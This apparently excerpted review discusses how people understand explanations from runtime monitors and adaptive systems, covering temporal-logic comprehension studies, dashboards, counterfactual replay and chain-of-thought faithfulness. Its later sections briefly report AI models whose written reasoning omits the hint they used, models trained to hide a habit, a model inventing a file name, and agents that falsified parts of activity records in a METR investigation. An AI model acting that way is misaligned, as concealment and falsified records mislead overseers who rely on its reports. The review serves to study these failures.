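A correct explanation is useful only if its readers draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers can test this by asking questions with known answers, such as which event broke a rule. They can also ask whether an explanation seems clear, useful or trustworthy, though these ratings can differ from the test results. Beyer and colleagues found that the field has no standard way of evaluating self-explanation, which makes studies hard to compare.

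### Reading and writing the rules

Proof trees and contrastive explanations both refer to a formula, so a reader who misunderstands the formula will probably misunderstand the explanation. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how often people misunderstand LTL formulas. The study began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk and the audience, some of whom knew the logic, didn't notice.

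The team asked people with some training in LTL to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, the delivery robot's Rule A becomes "low → next charging", which applies only to step 0. The battery was not low then, so a monitor would immediately output "satisfied". Its explanation would be valid for the formula but useless to the operators, because the monitor would never report the violation at step 3.

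Students also misunderstood "until". About half of the 57 thought that "x until y" could hold even if y never happened. Someone who believes this would expect a robot that travels for its whole shift without docking to satisfy "travelling until docked". A proof tree that ends in the missing docking might correct the reader, or the reader might think the monitor is faulty. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) turns such misconceptions into teaching material, for example by contrasting the correct reading of "x until y" with one in which x must also stop when y begins.

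One later task comes close to what an explaining monitor does. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues showed people an LTLf formula and a short trace that violated it, and asked them why it did. For example, a trace in which the red light never comes on violates "eventually red". The instructions suggested four possible reasons: the trace was too short, it was too long, only an infinite trace could satisfy the formula, or the wrong lights were on.

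In 2023, 22 students got 20 per cent of their answers wrong. A year later, 18 students on the same course got 4 per cent wrong, and 24 people connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics got 22 per cent wrong. The symposium group's higher error rate does not show that they understood less than the students, because they answered a random selection of the questions, many of them in a 15-minute session, and had no lecture on LTLf beforehand. The 2023 students also had to choose from a fixed list of reasons and struggled when two seemed to apply, whereas the 2024 students could answer in their own words. Even people who knew the logic sometimes gave the wrong reason for a violation in a tiny trace, so a monitor's explanation could help.

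### Judging whether a rule is good enough

Operators also have to judge whether a rule would prevent bad outcomes. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position in a simple grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic that restricted the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win for blue and, if not, whether the specification allowed a losing plan or ruled out all plans. Each person judged 30 cases and earned extra money for each correct answer.

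On average, the participants got 45 per cent right, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing at random among the three answers. But half of the 60 specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who called every specification valid would have scored about 50 per cent.

People called specifications valid more often than not, both when they were valid and when they allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone who did the same with the robot's original Rule B would miss its flaw, because the rule looks sensible to anyone who imagines only one customer.

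The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher than the other 49, but they were also overconfident, and were very sure of their answers whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use.

The study also compared three ways of presenting a specification: as a formula, as indented English text and as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. This suggests that translating symbols into words, as some explanation tools do, may please readers without making them more accurate.

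Judging every plan that a rule permits is much harder than following the reasons for one verdict on one trace, so these results do not show that people would fail to understand a proof tree. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data on a simpler task, deciding whether a given trace satisfied a formula, and found higher scores. Even on this task, one group did not give significantly more correct answers than wrong ones for traces that violated the formula, which are the traces a monitor's users most need to recognise.

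Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made a system interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. Siu's team recommends showing example runs next to a specification, and asking people to choose the valid specification from several instead of judging one alone. Both are sensible responses to the bias towards answering "valid", but the experiment did not test either.

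### Explanations of learned adaptation decisions

The best direct evidence on adaptive systems concerns XRL-DINE, a dashboard that explains decisions made by reinforcement learning. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a web application that can add or remove servers and lower a setting called the dimmer. Lowering the dimmer keeps users satisfied under heavy load but reduces revenue.

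XRL-DINE trains a separate learner for each goal. Each learner estimates the long-term reward of every action, and the system takes the action with the highest total. To make the contributions easier to compare, the dashboard subtracts each learner's lowest estimate from all of its estimates, so that its worst action scores zero. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern of one decision in the paper:

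| Goal | No change | Add a server | Remove a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Revenue | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Running costs | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | 9 | 8 | 3 |

The system makes no change. User satisfaction contributes most to that choice, but the choice depends on running costs, because without them adding a server would score higher, 8 to 7. A developer who wanted another server could therefore try giving running costs less weight.

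In the study, 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers, used the dashboard to answer eight multiple-choice questions about 21 steps of a run. They had to say why the system was in a certain state, why it had made one decision instead of another, how certain it was and which goals it was pursuing. The participants knew the goals and the available actions, but not the reward function the developers had written.

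Participants answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with an expected 21 per cent for random guessing. The 22 people who had also passed a check on the introductory material scored 82 per cent. Scores on individual questions ranged from 61 to 94 per cent. The two lowest were for questions about the reasons for a particular decision and its alternatives, which are the kind that contrastive explanations are meant to answer.

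Random guessing is a weak comparison because the dashboard also displays the load and the number of servers, and a careful engineer might answer some questions from those charts alone. Metzger and colleagues left out a control group because they thought people without XRL-DINE would have no realistic chance of understanding the decisions. That may be true, but the study could not test it without a control group. In addition, 23 people started the questionnaire and did not finish. If they gave up because the dashboard confused them, the score of 76 per cent is too high.

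Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) published a larger study under the same title, this time with a control group. They divided 73 engineers into a group with access to XRL-DINE and a group without it, then measured how well both groups answered questions about the decisions and how confident they were in their answers. This is the right design for isolating the dashboard's effect, but the abstract does not state which group did better.

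In the 2023 study, the participants also rated the dashboard after completing the tasks. Their ratings of its usefulness were 64 per cent positive and 15 per cent negative, and their ratings of its ease of use were 53 per cent positive and 28 per cent negative. The statement that the dashboard would make their job easier received the most positive ratings, at 72 per cent, but this is hard to interpret because 45 per cent of the participants were students. The ratings are useful for improving the display, which several participants criticised, but the test scores are much better evidence that people understood the decisions.

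Even the test scores cover only decisions the system had already made. Participants did not have to predict what it would do under a new load, or find and correct a mistake in a reward function. Metzger and colleagues built XRL-DINE largely to help with debugging, so a natural next step would be to test it with deliberately faulty reward functions.

### Causal explanations of driving

The evidence on autonomous driving consists mainly of people's ratings. *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* (Gyevnar, 2024) summarises work on CEMA, a system that answers questions about a vehicle's decisions. Suppose a car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down, and a passenger asks why. CEMA goes back to the moment before the lane change and simulates many ways the situation could have developed. It then measures how strongly each feature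 of the situation correlates with the lane change.

For example, suppose the vehicle in front slows down in 50 of 100 simulations, and the car changes lanes in 45 of those 50 and in 5 of the other 50. The correlation is 0.8, so CEMA would rank the slow vehicle highly as a cause. If a van on the other side of the road were present in half of the simulations and made no difference to how often the car changed lanes, its correlation would be zero, and CEMA would leave it out.

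Gyevnar reports that CEMA found the correct and relevant causes in all four driving scenarios tested, even when many irrelevant vehicles were present. In a separate study, 200 participants judged its explanations to be at least as correct and relevant as those written by other people. This suggests that CEMA selects the kinds of causes that people expect.

However, passengers who call an explanation correct are judging whether it fits what they saw, and a false reason could fit equally well. The tests on the four scenarios are therefore better evidence of correctness than the ratings. Neither result shows that the explanations help passengers predict the car's next manoeuvre. Researchers could test this by pausing a new scene just before the car acts and asking what it will do, then comparing the answers of people who had received earlier explanations with those of people who had not.

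Gyevnar argues that explanations should help people know when to trust a system and when not to, instead of just raising their trust, and acknowledges that his work has not yet sufficiently addressed this. If an explanation raises passengers' trust equally in a car that works well and in one that often fails to detect cyclists, the average trust rating improves, but the passengers in the second car are worse off. A useful study would include both cars and check whether people take over from the second one more often.

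### The missing comparison for monitors

None of these studies gave people a monitor's proof tree or contrastive explanation. WhyMon's display helped its developers, but they already knew the tool and the logic. The other results don't show how much a proof tree would help an engineer who has just received an unexpected verdict.

A suitable experiment would give engineers the same rule, verdict and log of several hundred steps, and divide them into four groups:

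- one with nothing else
- one with the relevant steps of the log highlighted
- one with a proof tree
- one with contrastive explanations

The highlighted log matters because a proof tree both directs the reader to a few events and shows how the verdict follows from them. If highlighting worked just as well, engineers might not need to read the derivation, though it would still be useful for checking the monitor.

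Participants would explain the violation, name a minimal change to the events that would have prevented it, and predict the verdict on a slightly different run. A proof tree might help more with explaining the violation, and contrastive explanations with finding the change, so a single overall score could hide the difference.

Some cases should contain a faulty rule or a log with a missing event, so that the right response to a valid proof is to question the rule or the log. These are the cases where a convincing explanation could do harm, given the bias that Siu and colleagues found. The researchers should also record how long people take and how confident they are, because an explanation that makes people equally sure of right and wrong answers is dangerous even if they like it.

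Short examples would make poor test material because people may explain most of them correctly without help. If people explain 80 per cent of violations correctly without help and 90 per cent with a proof tree, a study that asks each person one question would need about 200 people per group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Longer traces and more complex rules would leave more room for improvement, and engineers are also most likely to need help with them.

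## Why an explained verdict may not explain the action

An engineer who fully understands a proof tree may still repair the wrong part of the robot, because different faults can produce the same tree.

### Two histories behind one trace

Suppose the delivery robot's planner has a reserve limit. When the battery is low and the robot is carrying a parcel, the planner finishes the delivery first only if the battery predictor forecasts that at least 15 per cent of the charge will remain afterwards. In the six-step run, the charge actually fell to 12 per cent by the time of the delivery, so the robot should have gone to the charger. It could have delivered first in either of these ways, with invented figures:

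- **Wrong forecast:** the predictor forecast 17 per cent, which was above the limit, so the planner continued with the delivery.
- **Changed priority:** the predictor correctly forecast 12 per cent. But a week earlier, after several late deliveries, the managing system had ranked delivery above charging, which removed the limit.

Both histories leave the same six-step trace. In both, the monitor for Rule A outputs "violated" at step 3 with the same seven-node proof tree. The sufficient explanation and the two contrastive explanations are also the same.

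A better algorithm would not help, because the rules for building a proof tree use only the trace and the formula. Fionda and colleagues likewise define an explanation problem as a pair of a trace and a formula, so two histories with the same trace pose the same problem and have the same solutions.

Ferrando's condition for sufficient observations makes the difficulty precise. Let b(τ) be the answer to "which history occurred?". The two histories give the monitor the same input, so obs(τ) = obs(τ′), but b(τ) ≠ b(τ′). The observations are therefore not sufficient for this question, and no program that receives only the trace can answer it correctly in both cases. Ferrando applies the condition to what a monitor should report or permit. Applying it to the causes of an action goes beyond his paper, but his proof allows it.

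A program could still make a good guess at the cause. If nine out of ten such violations in the past came from wrong forecasts, a wrong forecast would be the best first thing to check, but that guess would be wrong for every robot whose priority had changed.

### Recording decisions as well as events

Two extra records from step 2 would distinguish the histories. The table includes a third history, in which the forecast was wrong and the limit was missing.

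| Record | Wrong forecast | Changed priority | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast charge after the delivery | 17% | 12% | 17% |
| Reserve limit | 15% | none | none |

Engineers can tell a wrong forecast from a changed priority using a record of either the forecast or the limit. If both faults can occur together, they need both records, because the forecast alone cannot distinguish a wrong forecast (first column) from both faults together (third column), and the limit alone cannot distinguish a changed priority (second column) from both. A dated log of adaptations would also show when the limit disappeared and what prompted the change.

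Once these records are in the trace, a monitor can check the robot's internal decisions. One rule might require every forecast to be within three percentage points of the charge measured after the delivery, and another might require a reserve limit to be set at all times. The wrong forecast breaks the first rule and the missing limit breaks the second, so the proof tree now leads to the faulty component. This deals well with the problem of identical traces, as long as someone has thought of the fault and written a rule for it.

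Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, designed an architecture of this kind and tested it in simulated driving scenarios. A "reasonableness monitor" around each of a car's subsystems diagnoses and explains local errors. Another component reconciles the subsystems' conflicting accounts and produces an argument tree, which can be queried to find what supports a conclusion or what would have changed it. The subsystems must communicate in a common symbolic language, so engineers have to translate a neural network's output into symbols the other parts can use.

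Monitoring internal decisions also requires the system to have separate decisions to record. If a single network turned sensor readings directly into wheel movements, it might have no forecast or reserve limit to log. If there is a forecast, a rule can show that it was wrong, but the engineer still has to find out why the predictor produced it.

### Surprising behaviour that breaks no rule

Suppose the robot sets out with a full battery, takes a long way round the building and still delivers on time. The customer asks why it took that route. The robot broke no rule, although a monitor may be able to explain why it complied. Fionda and colleagues give the example of a delivery agent whose battery is never low during a run. That alone guarantees that the agent keeps the charging rule. The same explanation is correct for this robot, but it doesn't tell the customer why the robot took the long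 route.

The operators could add a rule that no route may be more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. The detour would then violate the rule, and the proof of the violation would contain the two lengths, but the customer already knew that the route was long.

Anomaly detection can start a search for the reason without needing a rule for every possible surprise. Beyer and colleagues describe an early approach that detects an anomaly and then assigns it to a cluster of cases with similar causes. The robot's detector might flag the route because it is longer than 99 per cent of earlier trips between the same two places. The system could then offer a blocked corridor as the explanation if that was the usual cause of similar detours.

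Explaining a new detour by comparing it with earlier cases assumes that people diagnosed those cases correctly and that the new detour has the same cause. It also depends on what the robot usually does. If the robot's map has always included a wall that does not exist, the long route is normal and the detector does not flag it. After a major adaptation, many sensible routes may be unusual, and the detector will flag them until it has enough new data.

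### Rules and motives

Rule A gives the operators a reason to judge that the robot should not have delivered at step 4 before charging. Philosophers call this a normative reason and distinguish it from a motivating reason, which is the consideration that led someone to act. The planner in the two histories does not use Rule A. It compares a forecast with a limit, or ranks delivery first, and it would do the same if the operators deleted the rule.

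The difference is easier to overlook when a robot complies. Two robots might both go to the charger as soon as their batteries are low, one because Rule A is built into its planner and the other because it waits for its next parcel at the depot, which happens to be beside the charger. Both satisfy the rule, and their traces can be identical. But if the owners move the depot, the second robot will start to run low without charging, and operators who assumed it was following the rule will have no warning.

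One solution is to build the agent around explicit goals and beliefs, as in belief-desire-intention (BDI) programming. A BDI agent has beliefs about its situation, a set of goals and a library of plans. Each plan specifies the goal it serves and the beliefs under which it applies. For example, a robot with the belief "battery low" and the goal "keep the battery charged" would choose the plan "go to the charger". An explanation that cites this belief and goal gives the actual reason for the choice, because the program used them to make it. Engineers can also write Rule A into the program as a goal, so that the robot charges for the same reason the operators want it to.

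The drawback is that people have to write the goals, conditions and plans, and foresee the situations in which the robot will need them. Learned components can still supply the beliefs. If the battery predictor adds "17 per cent will remain" to the belief store, the program can report that belief but cannot explain how the predictor produced it.

A goal explains an action only if it helped to select that action. If a learned planner chose the action and a separate module then attached the most fitting goal from a list, the result would look like a BDI explanation but could be wrong every time. A goal in a language model's prompt may also fail to explain the action, because it is one input among many and may not have affected the choice.

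### From a component's input to its output

Suppose the engineers log all of the battery predictor's inputs and outputs, and find that a route of 400 metres, a load of 6 kilograms and a temperature of 2 degrees produced the forecast of 17 per cent. The predictor may have ignored the cold, or it may have handled the cold well and underestimated the effect of the load. A single input and output fit both possibilities.

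A simpler predictor, such as a weighted sum, would avoid the problem because anyone can calculate how much each input contributed. A simpler predictor is the best choice if it is accurate enough. If the system needs a neural network, the engineers can run the network again with a different input or examine its internal computation.

### Replaying a decision with one factor changed

In a replay, engineers restore the component to its state at the time of the decision, change one factor and run it again. For the planner, they could correct the forecast to 12 per cent, restore the limit of 15 per cent, or do both:

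| History | Correct the forecast | Restore the limit | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | charges first | delivers first | charges first |
| Changed priority | delivers first | charges first | charges first |
| Both faults | delivers first | delivers first | charges first |

Each history has a different pattern, so the replays identify the cause and test the repair. But when both faults are present, neither change alone is enough, just as preventing only Suzy's throw or only Billy's would not have saved the bottle. An engineer who changed one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

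A replay requires the complete input and the exact version of the component, including what it had learned by then. If the component makes random choices, the engineers also have to save those choices or repeat the replay many times. An ordinary event log is not enough. For example, AgenticRV's replay function reruns the monitors on the recorded events but does not repeat the agent's decision.

The changed input must also be one that could occur, just as an edited trace must be. Lowering the forecast is easy because it is a single number, but moving a customer may also change the route, the travel time and the expected use of charge. To find out what would have happened several steps later, the engineers also need a simulator, and the answer will depend on the simulator's accuracy.

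In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment for language models. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, so it can start without a violation. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

An investigator asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but 26 of the model's 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained this mistake, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors.

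In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because it was instructed to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A monitor would not flag the invented name unless it had a rule about which files exist.

A complete investigation with a leading model costs about one or two dollars, which is cheap for a single incident but expensive for every decision an agent makes. Some edits also change more than one thing, so their effects are hard to interpret. Other behaviour is unstable. For example, the main character's name in a generated story may change from Sarah to Anna after any small change to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues exclude such cases from their test set, but an engineer investigating an incident cannot.

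With 30 responses to each version and rates near one half, the difference between the rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a small observed effect could easily be due to chance. Even if removing a factor does reduce a behaviour from 60 to 40 per cent of responses, the recorded run might have gone the same way without that factor. Replaying an agent that sends payments or deletes files also requires simulated tools, and the simulation may leave out something that influenced the original choice.

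Karvonen and colleagues describe their explanations as testable claims about behaviour, not accounts of a model's internal computation. Their experiments show that the parameter names affected Gemma's answer, but not how the network processed them.

### Looking inside a network

Interpretability research studies that internal process and can reveal a method that no log of inputs and outputs would contain. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that traced which internal features contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer when it added 36 and 59. Some features worked like entries in a lookup table, such as "add something near 36 to something near 60", and others carried out addition. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup.

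Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such methods help explain ordinary behaviour. They used three tools that read activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its output. One lists the active features with a short description of each, another describes activations in free text, and the third answers questions about them. An AI model estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, both from a transcript alone and from the transcript with up to five uses of a tool.

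None of the tools improved the predictions across two target models and predictor models from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The tool that writes free text explicitly described a causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The same kinds of tool had worked well in earlier tests on models trained to hide an unusual habit. A hidden habit can appear in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. Ordinary causes, such as misleading parameter names, are already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations adds little. Methods that change activations and observe the effect may do better, but the tests excluded them because they come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess.

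For now, replay is the more reliable way to test a proposed cause when engineers can change the factor cleanly. Interpretability is most needed when they cannot, for example when a model may have acted as it did because it suspected a test but never wrote this down. In such cases it is also hard to check whether the interpretability tool's answer is right.

### A language model's written reasoning

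Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text appears to give the agent's reasons, which a trace of events lacks. If an agent writes "The customer is near, so I will deliver first", an operator may feel that no further explanation is needed.

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision, though it need not describe every computation. They warn that researchers often assume faithfulness without testing it. In their sample of papers on chain-of-thought methods, 14 of the 37 about autonomous systems relied on the chain of thought to interpret the model.

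One common test puts a suggested answer in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models tested usually chose the suggested answer, and often would have chosen another without it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. These models date from early 2025, and other researchers have cautioned that such tests can overstate the problem. But even if models acknowledged the suggestion much more often, some decisions would still come with a convincing explanation that omits the main cause.

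The rate will probably be different for a robot's planner. *Lie to Me*, a study of reasoning models, reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well. It also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model planning a route with ten stops may depend on its written reasoning, while a model choosing between delivering and charging could settle on an answer before it writes anything.

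An unfaithful explanation can lead engineers to examine the wrong component. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its written reasoning mentions no obstacles. Engineers who trusted this reasoning would look for a failure to detect the cyclist, although the fault was in the classification.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, investigators used records of messages and actions to reconstruct which agents had done what, although the records were incomplete and the agents had falsified parts of some of them. The agents' written reasoning gave apparent motives and showed that they often knew their behaviour was unintended. However, AI agents did much of the reading for the investigators, who did not closely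 check the resulting classification of motives.

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the text and checks whether they affect what the model writes next. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if information from the prompt reaches the answer through it. If changing the reasoning leaves the answer the same, the model may be answering directly from the prompt and using the text only to justify its answer.

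*Position* (2026) describes another test, in which engineers change the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning. If the robot's planner wrote that it delivered first because the customer was near, engineers could replay the decision with the customer farther away. If the planner then chose to charge, the distance did matter. If it still delivered first, either the stated reason was wrong or another reason would have been enough without it. An explanation that passes this test may still be incomplete, because a factor that the planner never mentioned, such as an instruction in the customer's message, may also have mattered.

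Engineers could also ask the model afterwards what would have changed its decision. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer such questions about their own behaviour, which substantially improved the models' predictions. To test whether the models were drawing on special knowledge of themselves, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about their own behaviour and on data about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the experiment gave no reason to trust a model's account of itself over that of an outside model trained on the same evidence.
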